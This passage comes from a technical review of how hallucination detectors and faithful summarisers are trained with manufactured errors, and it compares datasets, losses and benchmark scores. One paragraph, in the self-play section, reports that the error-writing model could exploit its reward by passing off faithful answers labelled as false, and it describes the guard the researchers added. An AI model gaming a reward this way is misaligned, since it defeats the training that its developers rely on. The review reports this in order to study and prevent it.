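where *y* is 1 for a faithful summary and 0 for an unfaithful one. For "Bradford council approved £4.2m for a tram study", *y* is 0, so only the second half of the formula counts. If the detector gives this summary a probability of 0.80, the loss is −log 0.20, or 1.61. At a probability of 0.10 the loss is only 0.11. Unlike the ordinary loss for a summariser, this one falls only if the model learns to reject "Bradford". To get a yes or no, the researcher picks a threshold, often 0.5.

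This formula requires only one label for the whole summary. With a label for every word, the detector makes a prediction at each token instead of at the marker, and the loss is a sum over the tokens. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes turning such predictions into spans by keeping the tokens that score above a threshold and joining neighbouring ones. A detector can also learn to predict directly where an error starts and ends.

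*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) uses a different loss for spans. Its method hides a span of the generated text and has a model look for the matching part of the source. If *c* is the model's confidence in the best match, the loss is

- max(0, *c* − γₕ) for a hallucinated span
- max(0, γ_f − *c*) for a faithful one.

If γₕ is 0.2, a hallucinated span with a confidence of 0.5 has a loss of 0.3. The loss drops to zero once the confidence is 0.2 or lower, so training concentrates on the spans that the model still gets wrong.

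### FactCC's results

Kryściński and colleagues gave BERT a whole article and one summary sentence at a time. They trained it on their million or so edited sentences, then tested it on sentences from summarisation models. They labelled these sentences themselves because crowd workers disagreed too often. They used 931 of the labelled sentences to choose the best version of the detector and kept 503 for the test.

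For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on two datasets that people had written for related tasks. MNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled for whether one follows from the other, and FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia.

| Training data | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 51.51% | 0.09 |
| FEVER | 52.07% | 0.09 |
| FactCC's edited sentences | 74.15% | 0.51 |

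The first two detectors did little better than guessing. Kryściński and colleagues suggest that news articles differ too much from the texts in MNLI and FEVER, and that summarisers make different kinds of errors from those in the datasets. Another reason may be that they removed both datasets' "neutral" examples, in which one text neither supports nor contradicts the other. So the two detectors never saw an unsupported addition labelled as wrong.

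FactCC's lead was much smaller on a test from an earlier study. Each test item contains an article sentence, a correct claim and an incorrect claim, and the detector should score the correct claim higher. FactCC misordered 30.0% of the claim pairs, compared with 32.4% for the best of the older entailment models. Those models had been trained on single sentences, so this test suited them better.

The second version of the detector, FactCCX, has extra outputs that mark the start and end of the evidence in the article and of the error in the summary sentence. Its balanced accuracy was 72.88%, slightly lower than the first version's. FactCCX correctly rejected a sentence in which Angela Moore was at home resting with "his grandchildren". In the article, the person resting is the blues musician B.B. King, and Moore is a publicist.

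Kryściński and colleagues then tested whether the highlighted passages help people check summaries. With the highlights, the average time per sentence fell from 225 to 178 seconds, and agreement between checkers rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25. Agreement was still poor, and some of the rise may come from checkers following the same highlight, whether or not it was right. The comparison did not measure whether the checkers' verdicts became more accurate.

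### Changing only the training data

FactCC beat detectors trained for other tasks, but that says little about whether its edits are a good way to make false summaries. Lee and colleagues tested this by training the same classifier, with the same settings, on several sets of manufactured errors. The classifier was ELECTRA, a model similar to BERT. They measured balanced accuracy on four sets of human-labelled summaries from CNN/DailyMail and three from XSum:

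| Training data | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FactCC | 68.2% | 61.2% |
| DocNLI | 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Masks filled without the article | 62.8% | 54.5% |
| MFMA (masks filled with a masked article) | 73.9% | 60.9% |
| MSM (summary written from a masked article) | 69.7% | 53.6% |

On CNN/DailyMail, the detector trained on MFMA's data performed best, scoring more than five points higher than the one trained on FactCC's data. One article about a terrorist attack reported 147 people killed and 19 in critical condition, but the summary described all 147 as in critical condition. The MFMA detector rejected this summary, which the FactCC detector accepted.

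More than half of MFMA's lead comes from FactCC's own test set, where it scored 84.5% against 71.3%. On the other three test sets, its lead averages about three points. Lee and colleagues chose MFMA's masking rates using FactCC's validation sentences, which resemble its test set, so the three-point lead is probably a better guide to MFMA's advantage on other data.

MFMA loses its lead on XSum. Lee and colleagues point out that they made their negatives from CNN/DailyMail alone, while DocNLI also includes examples from human-written datasets. This can't explain why MFMA did no better than FactCC, whose data also comes only from CNN/DailyMail. None of the training sets prepared the classifier well for XSum's heavier rewording. MFMA still leads FactCC by 60.6 to 55.5 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful summaries, but DocNLI is close behind at 60.2.

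### Finding the wrong words

Zhou and colleagues trained a detector to label every word as hallucinated or not. They gave RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, the source, the original reference and the version that BART had corrupted. The original reference can help the model learn, but the model can also just compare the two versions and flag whatever differs. To discourage this, they deleted half of the reference's words at random. The detector gets no reference when it is used after training.

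The full loss was

L = L_pred + 0.5 · L_mlm,

where L_pred is the loss on the word labels. L_mlm is the loss on a second task, restoring masked words in the source and the correct reference, which they found made the detector better at the first.

They tested it on XSum summaries from four systems, in which people had marked the unsupported words. The simplest baseline flags every word that does not occur in the source, and a better one also accepts synonyms. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the F1 score for flagging every word in every summary. If a share *r* of all the words is hallucinated, this score is 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

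| Summariser | Words hallucinated | Not in source | Not in source, allowing synonyms | Detector | Flag everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PtGen | 46.1% | 57.2 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 63.1 |
| TConvS2S | 52.9% | 54.3 | 63.7 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| TranS2S | 46.7% | 53.8 | 58.7 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| BERTS2S | 37.5% | 55.1 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 54.6 |

The detector beat both baselines on all four systems, but flagging every word would have earned a higher F1 on two of them, because F1 is lenient when nearly half the words are wrong. On PtGen's summaries, the detector did modestly better than chance. Its F1 and the number of words it flagged imply that about 57% of the flagged words were hallucinated, compared with 46% of all words. One handicap was RoBERTa's 512-token limit, which cut an average of 158 tokens from each article, along with any evidence in them.

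Zhou and colleagues also used their word labels to train generators, though only for translation. In self-training, one model translates sentences that have no human translation, and a second model trains on the results, mistakes included. They ran a detector over these translations and left the flagged words out of the loss:

L = −Σₜ (1 − *h*ₜ) log p(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*),

where *h*ₜ is 1 if the detector flagged word *t* and 0 if it did not. The model still reads the flagged words as context but no longer learns to produce them. On a test of Chinese patents, this raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 19.97 to 21.02. An existing method that drops whole sentences lowered it to 19.37, presumably because most of a faulty translation is still useful. The share of hallucinated words fell from 12.6% to 7.3%, but the same detector did the counting, so the BLEU score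 is stronger evidence.

### Removing the evidence instead

All these detectors learned from altered summaries. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a detector whose training data mostly keeps the claim and changes the source. One of its two procedures starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts. For the tram reference, one of them would be that Leeds council approved a tram study.
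2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. These might be "Leeds council voted on a tram study on Tuesday" and "Every proposal put to the council on Tuesday passed".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out. Without the second sentence above, there was a vote but nobody can tell how it went, so the claim has lost its support.

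The same claim appears in the training data once as supported and once as unsupported. The detector therefore has to use the source to classify it, because it can't rely on the odd wording that reveals many swaps and infills.

The other procedure starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, a program deletes sentences from the passage one at a time, and GPT-4 checks whether the passage still supports each fact in the summary. GPT-4's accuracy in these checks limits the accuracy of the labels.

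The two procedures produced just 14,000 examples. The best version of MiniCheck was Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, trained on these and 21,000 examples from ANLI, an entailment dataset whose examples had fooled earlier models. *MiniCheck* also introduced a test, LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten human-labelled datasets of claims, mostly from recent language models. On this test, balanced accuracy averaged 74.7% for MiniCheck and 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

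The manufactured examples seem to account for most of MiniCheck's success. The same Flan-T5 model scored only 61.4% when trained on the full ANLI dataset alone. AlignScore, an older detector, reached 70.4% after training on 4.7 million examples.

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that the claims in MiniCheck's data were too simple. They had GPT-4o list the relations between people, places and things in each source, then counted how many linked relations each claim depended on. In MiniCheck's document-based data, 71% of claims depended on only one relation, compared with 43% of sentences in summaries written by language models.

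Lei and colleagues therefore built claims from longer chains. A program picks three or four linked relations from a document, and GPT-4o writes a claim that uses them all. For example, a longer version of the tram story might produce the claim "The firm that Leeds council hired for its tram study also designed Sheffield's bus station". GPT-4o then rewrites the document to remove one link, such as the firm's work in Sheffield. Removing the link makes the claim unsupported, so no model has to judge the result, but this relies on GPT-4o removing the link completely. They also turned difficult question-and-answer pairs into claims.

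Lei and colleagues' best detector scored 77.2% on LLM-AggreFact, which by then had 11 datasets, compared with 75.5% for MiniCheck and 75.9% for GPT-4o. These scores are not directly comparable with MiniCheck's original ones, because Lei and colleagues used human-labelled examples to set a separate threshold for each dataset. They also ran each experiment only once, so a lead of one or two points may not be reliable.

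Lei and colleagues ran a more revealing test on supported claims that depend on several sentences of the source. They deleted part of the evidence for each claim and checked whether the detector then rejected it. Their best detector rejected 45% of the claims it had correctly accepted before, compared with 38% for a MiniCheck model of the same type. It still accepted more than half of the claims without evidence they needed, probably because it relied on wording shared by the claim and the source, as entailment models tend to do.

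### FaithLens

*FaithLens*, from December 2025, describes a detector that explains its verdicts. The detector is a version of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Given a source and a claim, it writes its reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, then the verdict.

Its training data is the public data behind FactCG, about 52,000 examples. These had labels but no explanations, so the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a much larger model, to write the reasoning, an explanation and its own verdict for the examples used in the first stage of training. They kept an example only if it passed three filters:

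- **Correct label.** DeepSeek's verdict had to match the label in the dataset.
- **Useful explanation.** The explanation had to make the untrained Llama model more confident of the right label.
- **Variety.** The researchers grouped the examples by meaning and took a typical one from each group. A new example had to help Llama with at least half of these typical cases when it appeared in the prompt.

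The filters cut the total to about 28,000 examples. Llama first learned to imitate the filtered answers. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to the same problem and training favours those that earn a higher reward:

R = R_pred + R_exp + R_format

Each term is 0 or 1. R_pred is 1 if the verdict is correct, and R_format is 1 if the answer is laid out correctly. R_exp is 1 if a second, untrained copy of Llama reaches the right verdict after reading the explanation. A vague explanation should therefore earn less than one that identifies the error. But an explanation that only stated the verdict might also earn this reward, since the second copy could repeat it.

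The researchers tested FaithLens on the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets and on HoVer, a set of claims that require multi-step reasoning. They used a cleaned version of these tests because an earlier study found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. The scores are macro-F1, so they can't be compared with the balanced accuracies above.

| Version | Average macro-F1 |
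| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 before training | 56.3 |
| Trained on all 52,000 labels, without explanations | 79.1 |
| FaithLens without the filters | 81.2 |
| FaithLens without reinforcement learning | 82.6 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 |

FactCG, which has fewer than half a billion parameters, scored 78.2 on the same tests. A model almost twenty times larger gained only about a point from the same labels, so the rest of FaithLens's improvement came from the explanations, the filters and the reinforcement learning.

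GPT-5.2, a large general model from OpenAI, averaged 86.1, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Think averaged 84.4. FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. The cost comparison used 1,200 examples, and if the scores come from the same examples, chance could move an average by about a point. The models differ much more clearly in cost, with FaithLens at $0.10 and GPT-5.2 at $15.30.

FaithLens's explanations are harder to assess. GPT-4.1 rated them 90.4 out of 100 on average, below the 94.4 it gave GPT-5.2's. In a human comparison on 120 examples, people found FaithLens's explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but slightly preferred GPT-4o's for readability.

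### Training the error-writer against the detector

FaithLens learned from a fixed set of examples. As a detector improves, more of these become too easy to teach it anything. *Hallucination Self-Play* (July 2026) addresses this by training two copies of a small model in turn. One copy writes false answers to questions about a source, and the other learns to detect them.

The writer's reward depends on how often the detector catches the error in ten attempts. If the detector catches it at least once, the reward is 1 − *q*, where *q* is the share of attempts that succeed. An error caught three times in ten gets a reward of 0.7, and one caught every time gets 0. The reward is also 0 if the detector never catches the error, since it may be too hard to learn from.

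The writer can exploit the reward by producing a faithful answer that is labelled as false. The detector will usually pass such an answer, and if it flags the answer even once, the writer earns a high reward. To prevent this, an answer earns a reward only if it leaves out the known correct answer to the question or contains a name that is in neither the question nor the source. The second condition is much like Cao and Wang's test for new entities, and it could also let through true background information. Refusals and empty answers lose a point. The researchers checked ten answers produced with these rules and ten produced without them by hand, and found that nine answers were false with the rules and none were false without them.

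With a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters, the detector's average macro-F1 on LLM-AggreFact rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When the writer stayed fixed, the score rose to 83.3 after the first round, but a second round of training on the same writer's errors lowered it to 73.6. The detector did not learn from manufactured errors alone, since its first stage of training used reasoning selected with the help of human labels from RAGTruth, a dataset of errors by language models.

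The table compares the main detectors on the same cleaned tests. The self-play detector was not evaluated on HoVer, so the averages cover only the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets, and some differ slightly from the published figures.

| Model | Parameters | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Average of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactCG | 0.4 billion | 76.9 | 68.1 | 78.6 |
| MiniCheck (larger version) | 7 billion | 70.0 | 72.7 | 81.2 |
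| Self-play detector | 4 billion | 71.4 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 84.9 | 79.0 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | Much larger | 86.8 | 76.8 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Not published | 87.9 | 72.7 | 86.4 |

The average score can be a poor guide to performance on news summaries. The self-play detector is close to FaithLens on XSum but more than 13 points behind on CNN/DailyMail. It was trained on answers to questions, which may have prepared it poorly for multi-sentence summaries.

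### Detectors outside their training data

Small detectors look weaker in the comparison by Huang and Lane, who tested six of them, including MiniCheck but not FactCG or FaithLens. They also prompted GPT-5-mini, a general model, to do the same job. On FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten recent language models, GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.49 for finding unfaithful sentences, compared with 0.39 for the best small detector and 0.38 for MiniCheck.

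The small detectors' scores also varied more between kinds of text. A Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth's human labels had an F1 of 0.84 for marking unsupported spans in RAGTruth's own summaries, but only 0.32 on FaithBench. GPT-5-mini scored 0.54 on RAGTruth and 0.39 on FaithBench. Part of the Llama 2 model's drop comes from the scoring, which seems to give full marks for flagging nothing in a faithful summary. A detector that flags little therefore scores well on RAGTruth, where only 3% of the words in summaries are unsupported.

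Huang and Lane traced some of the failures to the share of errors in the training data. The RAGTruth model was trained on summaries with few errors and flagged too little elsewhere. 96% of the PsiloQA detector's training examples contained errors, and it flagged too much. Its F1 on RAGTruth's summaries was 0.05. Huang and Lane recommend including enough examples of rare errors while keeping, or explicitly allowing for, the error rate expected in use. Manufactured datasets rarely match that rate. FactCC's dataset, for example, has a far larger share of false examples than current models produce.

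## Whether manufactured errors resemble real ones

A detector can do well on manufactured errors but badly on real summaries. Sometimes the cause is wrong training labels, which arise when the corrupted summary is still true or the reference was already false. In other cases the labels are right, but the manufactured errors are unlike those that summarisers make.

### Wrong labels

Swapping a name leaves a sentence true if the new name is also correct. If the source said that Leeds and Bradford councils had each approved £4.2m for a tram study, replacing "Leeds" with "Bradford" in the reference summary would produce another faithful summary, but the program would label it unfaithful.

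Other edits also leave the summary factually correct. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on one CNN article about a firetruck that sank into a waterlogged sinkhole. FactCC's procedure changed "firetruck" to "fire engine", which they count as an error, though most readers would call it a synonym. Falsesum changed "swallowed by sinkhole" to "swallowed by water", which the article supports. DocNLI's program made four edits to the reference summary, and only one, changing "morning" to "night", introduced a factual error.

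References can also be wrong before anyone corrupts them. In XSum, the reference is the opening sentence of a BBC article and the source is the rest, which may not contain the same information. Goyal and Durrett cite an earlier finding that 75% of XSum's references are unfaithful or otherwise faulty. Corrupting a bad reference usually gives another bad summary, which is correctly labelled unfaithful, but the bad references themselves are wrongly labelled faithful. If XSum references labelled faithful made up half of a training set, 37.5% of all its labels would be wrong, and the detector would learn to accept invented details.

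In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, 59% of the reference sentences in the hospital records fail the automatic test of support. Of these, 47% have both an unsupported medical term and a low BERTScore, 38% have only an unsupported term, and 15% have only a low BERTScore. Checking terms alone would miss the last group. For example, one sentence says that social workers followed a patient after a stillbirth, but the matching note mentions the stillbirth and not the social workers.

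The simplest filter drops every reference that names an entity missing from the source. According to figures quoted in the same paper, this keeps 99% of CNN/DailyMail's references and 66% of XSum's. But if 75% of XSum's references are faulty, removing 34% of them would leave more than half of the faulty ones, and at least 62% of the remaining references would still be faulty. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, and the hospital team chose to repair its unsupported sentences instead.

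Filters for negatives have to remove summaries that are still true. Cao and Wang required a new name or a new link between words, which doesn't guarantee an error. A more direct check is to ask a model whether the source entails each supposed negative. Gekhman and colleagues came close to testing this with 100,000 of Falsesum's examples, both positives and negatives. They asked FLAN-PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, whether each summary could be inferred from its article, and used the answers as new labels.

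They then trained two sizes of T5 as detectors on these examples together with ANLI, the human-written entailment dataset that MiniCheck also used. With the new labels, the larger detector's average AUROC on five sets of human-labelled summaries rose from 80.8 to 85.3 (out of 100, where 50 is chance), and the smaller one's rose from 73.5 to 78.9. The wrong labels had therefore been lowering performance, even though the detectors trained on Falsesum's original labels had seemed good enough.

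### From held-out errors to real ones

A synthetic error can be correctly labelled and still be unrealistic. Belikova and Rykov warn that success on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, because synthetic errors reflect the procedure that made them. They didn't measure whether it carries over, but Goyal and Durrett had done so in 2021.

Goyal and Durrett first sorted real errors by hand into four categories:

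- **Entity errors** get a name, number or date wrong. One of their examples is "Paul Telstra", which merges Apple's lawyer Paul Anastassiou with the phone company Telstra.
- **Event errors** get wrong what happened or who was involved, as in "Leeds council turned down a £4.2m tram study".
- **Noun-phrase errors** attach a wrong description, as in "an underground tram study".
- **Other errors** include broken grammar and repeated words.

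They divided the first three categories into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. When both labelled the same 50 summaries, they agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time. When they marked the same error, they agreed on its category 84% of the time.

The errors in summaries differed greatly between the two news datasets. In 100 BART summaries of XSum articles, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. Summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles had far fewer errors, mostly intrinsic ones like the sentence about the Delaware boys. False summaries that imitate the errors found with one dataset will therefore poorly match those found with the other.

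To test what this does to detectors, they made false summaries in two ways. For the first, they used FactCC's swaps and other edits. For the second, they took the rewording of a sentence that a paraphrasing model ranked tenth, assuming it would contain more mistakes than the top-ranked one, and labelled the new information in it as false. They had 40,000 to 50,000 examples of each kind for each dataset.

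They trained three detectors, all based on ELECTRA. The first gives one verdict on the whole summary. The second judges each grammatical link between two words and rejects the summary if any link lacks support. In "Leeds council turned down a tram study", it should accept the link between "tram" and "study" and reject the one between "council" and "turned". The third also judges links, but it trains on labels for whole summaries. For an unfaithful summary, training maximises

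log ∏ P(link *a* is supported) + log[1 − ∏ P(link *b* is supported)],

where *a* runs over the links that also occur in the source and *b* over the rest. If there are two links of the second kind and the detector gives each a 0.9 probability of being supported, the term in square brackets is 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. Training raises it by making the detector doubt at least one of them.

The table gives each detector's accuracy on held-out manufactured errors, which it had not seen in training, and its balanced accuracy on about 500 real summaries from each dataset:

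| Training errors | Detector | CNN/DailyMail, held out | CNN/DailyMail, real | XSum, held out | XSum, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactCC's edits | Whole summary | 96.4% | 72.3% | 96.1% | 50.9% |
| FactCC's edits | Links | 95.4% | 76.7% | 94.3% | 51.2% |
| FactCC's edits | Links, summary labels | 94.8% | 75.2% | 95.3% | 53.6% |
| Paraphrases | Whole summary | 91.2% | 64.4% | 97.9% | 54.2% |
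| Paraphrases | Links | 97.3% | 72.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% |
| Paraphrases | Links, summary labels | 97.8% | 71.1% | 95.9% | 51.6% |

Every detector scored above 90% on held-out errors like those in its training data. Scores were 19 to 27 points lower on real CNN/DailyMail errors, and barely better than guessing on real XSum errors. During training on the CNN/DailyMail data, the held-out score rose steadily while the score on real errors fluctuated, so the held-out score was no guide to progress on real errors. Goyal and Durrett used human-labelled summaries to decide which version of each CNN/DailyMail detector to keep, so even the 76.7% depended on some human labels.

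Bad references probably contributed to the failure on XSum. Goyal and Durrett treated the XSum references as faithful and edited them to make their swaps, so most of their positive examples may have been mislabelled. But bad references can't be the whole explanation. Gekhman and colleagues later trained on FactCC's original data, whose positives come from the articles themselves, and tested on summaries from the same human-labelled XSum collection. The AUROC was still only 55.0 for the larger T5 and 62.7 for the smaller one.

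### What 2,000 human labels add

Goyal and Durrett next trained the same three detectors on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. Balanced accuracy on real XSum errors rose to 78.7% for the detector that judges links, but reached only 70.9% for the one that learns about links from summary labels and 65.6% for the one that judges whole summaries. Training on a small set of real errors therefore worked better than training on tens of thousands of manufactured ones, and much of the gain came from knowing which words were wrong.

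Researchers used the best detector to mark unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries, then left those words out of the loss when training a summariser. For each of 50 articles, seven people judged whether each summary was factual. The average share who accepted a summary as factual rose from 37.4% with ordinary training to 46.5% with this method. An existing method that ignores the reference summaries with the highest loss reached 39.1%.

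The same human labels, which mark real errors in summaries from a different dataset, helped little on CNN/DailyMail, where the best of the three detectors scored 55.9%. A detector trained on FactCC's artificial errors, made from CNN/DailyMail articles, had scored 76.7% on the same test, more than 20 points higher.

This complicates the case for human labels. The 78.7% came from a test in which the training and test summaries shared a dataset and a set of summarisers. When the dataset changed, training on human labels lost nearly all its benefit, just as training on manufactured errors had when the test moved from held-out manufactured errors to real ones. An XSum detector is trained mostly on invented details, so it may never learn to detect the wrongly merged facts that are common in CNN/DailyMail summaries. A detector trained on human labels for one kind of text therefore still needs to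 be tested on other kinds.

Changing the summariser mattered much less. In another test on XSum, the detector was trained on 2,000 summaries from other systems, with or without 200 more from the system under test. Leaving out the 200 lowered accuracy by 2.6 points for one system and raised it slightly for the other three. But these systems were all trained on XSum and came from the same few years, so the result does not show that labels from 2020 would suit current models.

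### Three ways to narrow the gap

Researchers have responded by imitating observed errors more closely, by collecting models' own mistakes and by mixing in human-labelled data. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments bear on all three. They made their own training data, also called TrueTeacher, without corrupting anything:

1. Train five sizes of T5 to summarise, using XSum.
2. Have each of them summarise CNN/DailyMail articles.
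3. Ask FLAN-PaLM whether each summary can be inferred from its article, and use the answer as the label.

This produced about 1.4 million examples and needed no reference summaries. FLAN-PaLM rejected 68% of the smallest model's summaries and 14% of the largest model's, so the errors came from both weak and strong summarisers.

To compare methods fairly, they took 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles, and trained the larger T5 on them with and without ANLI. These are the average AUROC scores on human-labelled summaries:

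| Training data | CNN/DailyMail | CNN/DailyMail, with ANLI | XSum | XSum, with ANLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI only | – | 81.1 | – | 85.0 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 84.2 | 65.1 | 81.3 |
| DocNLI | 81.7 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 87.8 | 69.7 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 86.0 |

Imitating real errors more closely clearly helped on CNN/DailyMail, where Falsesum scored six points higher than FactCC and did about as well as training on the models' own errors. On XSum, Falsesum's score fell to 69.7, far below that of ANLI alone. Manufactured errors also have to be updated as summarisers change, since FactCC's edits imitated the errors of 2019's models.

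Adding ANLI to FactCC's data recovered much of the loss on XSum, raising the score from 65.1 to 81.3. But the detector still did worse on XSum when trained on ANLI plus either FactCC's or Falsesum's data than when trained on ANLI alone. With the smaller T5, adding ANLI to FactCC's data did not help on XSum. ANLI is only a partial test of this remedy because its labels are for entailment between short texts. Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Goyal and Durrett tried the more obvious mixture of manufactured errors and human-labelled summaries.

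TrueTeacher was the only data that beat ANLI on both datasets. Gekhman and colleagues attribute its strength on XSum to the variety of model-written summaries. However, the T5 models that wrote those summaries had learned to summarise from XSum, so they probably picked up its style and its habit of adding unsupported details. The detector had therefore already seen this kind of summary, although it had not seen the XSum articles. A fairer test would use a third dataset that had no part in training the summarisers.

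They also tried to separate the effect of realistic text from that of better labels. For one version of their data, they flipped some of TrueTeacher's labels to make them about as unreliable as they believed Falsesum's to be. All four versions below include ANLI, and the scores are averages over the five test sets:

| Summaries | Labels | Larger T5 | Smaller T5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsesum | Falsesum | 80.8 | 73.5 |
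| Falsesum | FLAN-PaLM | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Written by models | FLAN-PaLM, some flipped | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| Written by models | FLAN-PaLM | 86.4 | 81.9 |

Better labels and more realistic summaries each closed most of the gap. When trained on Falsesum's summaries with FLAN-PaLM's labels, the larger detector came within 1.1 points of its score with TrueTeacher, so the manufactured text was less of a handicap than the results with Falsesum's original labels had suggested.

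The estimate of label quality behind the third row is rough. Gekhman and colleagues compare 83.5% accuracy for Falsesum with 89% for their own FLAN-PaLM labels, but the first figure comes from Utama and colleagues' check of negatives alone, while the second comes from an expert check of both positives and negatives. In the experts' sample, 49 of the 50 summaries that FLAN-PaLM had labelled unfaithful were unfaithful, so its negatives were much more accurate than Falsesum's. However, 10 of the 50 summaries it had labelled faithful contained errors it had missed.

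A second round of checking did not improve the detector. Gekhman and colleagues used FLAN-PaLM to recheck the summaries it had labelled faithful and discarded those with uncertain results, which made up 15% of the data. They estimated that this raised label accuracy by about five percentage points, but the detector's AUROC was 86.0, slightly below the 86.4 without the filter. Once labels are about 90% correct, further cleaning may matter less than it did for Falsesum.

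### Real errors from newer models

In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (October 2025), Huang, Yan and colleagues apply the same idea to training summarisers. They object that manufactured negatives start from reference summaries, which readers often like less than language models' summaries, and that these negatives miss the errors models really make. They also object to methods that treat a whole summary as bad, since usually only a few words are wrong. They base the claim about missed errors on Goyal and Durrett's 2021 results and did not test it on newer models.

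Four open language models wrote 111,897 summaries of news articles and chat dialogues, and GPT-4o marked unsupported spans in 43% of them. The errors depended heavily on the model. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4o marked unsupported spans in 64% of the summaries by the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 17% of those by the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Within those faulty summaries, it marked 14% of the smaller model's tokens and 8% of the larger model's. Because errors differ this much between models, a collection of real errors can also go out of date as models change.

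They compared three ways of using the marked spans. Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary loss on the unsupported words. Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on unfaithful summaries and subtracts part of the resulting change from the model's weights. Unlikelihood training keeps the ordinary loss for faithful summaries and, for unfaithful ones, uses

L = −ε Σ log(1 − p(*x*)),

where *x* runs over the unsupported words and ε sets their weight against the faithful summaries. If a summariser gives "Bradford" a probability of 0.30, its loss on that word before weighting is −log 0.70, or 0.36. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is only 0.01. Unlike the ordinary loss, this one penalises "Bradford" directly.

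On the dialogues, unlikelihood training raised the larger Llama's faithfulness score from 4.58 to 4.75 on a five-point scale, and task vector negation raised it to 4.76. GPT-4o produced both these scores and the labels, so the models may partly have learned its preferences. Scores from AlignScore, a separate detector, also rose, from 0.900 to 0.918 with unlikelihood training and 0.928 with task vector negation. Gradient ascent helped less and ruined the text if ε was too large.

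The comparison was with training on faithful summaries alone, so it shows that real errors with marked spans are useful, but not that they are more useful than marked swaps or infills would be. The researchers also do not establish how reliable GPT-4o's marks are, and they report no human check like the one for TrueTeacher.

### Evidence from translation and other tasks

Machine translation has a similar shortage of labelled errors. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, October 2026) corrupted the English side of Sinhala–English sentence pairs by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites and exchanging subjects with objects. It also used a translation model to rewrite sentences with high randomness. The resulting detector reached an AUROC of 0.970 on held-out errors of these kinds.

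They then tested whether the detector was using the Sinhala source. When they paired each translation with the wrong source, the AUROC fell to 0.540, so the detector depended on the source. But a second detector that never saw a source, even in training, still reached 0.850, so the corrupted English was often recognisable on its own. This probably matters for summaries too, since the edits are much like those researchers make to reference summaries.

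To remove rewrites that kept the original meaning, they discarded those with too high a BERTScore similarity to the reference, keeping 36%. Some harmless rewording still got through, so "stated" in place of "said" could be labelled an error, and the trained detector tended to flag synonyms in real translations. Of the 1,485 translations from each of eight systems, it flagged between 51 and 433. Nobody checked how many of those flags were correct, so it is unknown whether the detector can find natural errors.

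*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) made that check for German–English translation. Professional translators examined 3,415 translations flagged by various methods and found 294 hallucinations. One method, from Zhou and colleagues, used a detector trained on text that BART had corrupted. Most of the translations it flagged were correct, and it was among the worst methods at finding hallucinations. The best method that needed no reference translation used the average log-probability that the translation model assigned to the words in its output.

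That failure may not carry over to summaries. Guerreiro and colleagues count a translation as a hallucination only if it is detached from its source, as when a sentence about opening the windows and admiring the view becomes "The staff were very friendly and helpful". They class a wrong name as an ordinary translation error. Their test therefore shows that training on small, fluent corruptions prepares a detector poorly for detached translations, but it provides little evidence about whether a detector would catch "Bradford" in place of "Leeds".

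The evidence from human errors is mixed. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports that language models' results differed substantially between manufactured word replacements and 147 errors from published corrections. The researchers kept only errors that could be fixed by replacing words, so the difference appeared even though the real errors resembled swaps in form.

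*HalluPeer* reports a more encouraging result for scientific peer reviews. A detector trained only on manufactured errors found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector would have flagged about 250 sound reviews along with the 20 faulty ones.

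## Training the summariser against negatives

A detector can reject an error only after a summariser has written it. Researchers also train summarisers directly on false summaries, or negatives, to make such errors less likely. There are three main methods. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the words in a negative. Contrastive training, in the narrower sense used in this section, moves the model's internal representation of a negative away from those of the positives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a good summary relative to a bad one.

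### Unlikelihood training

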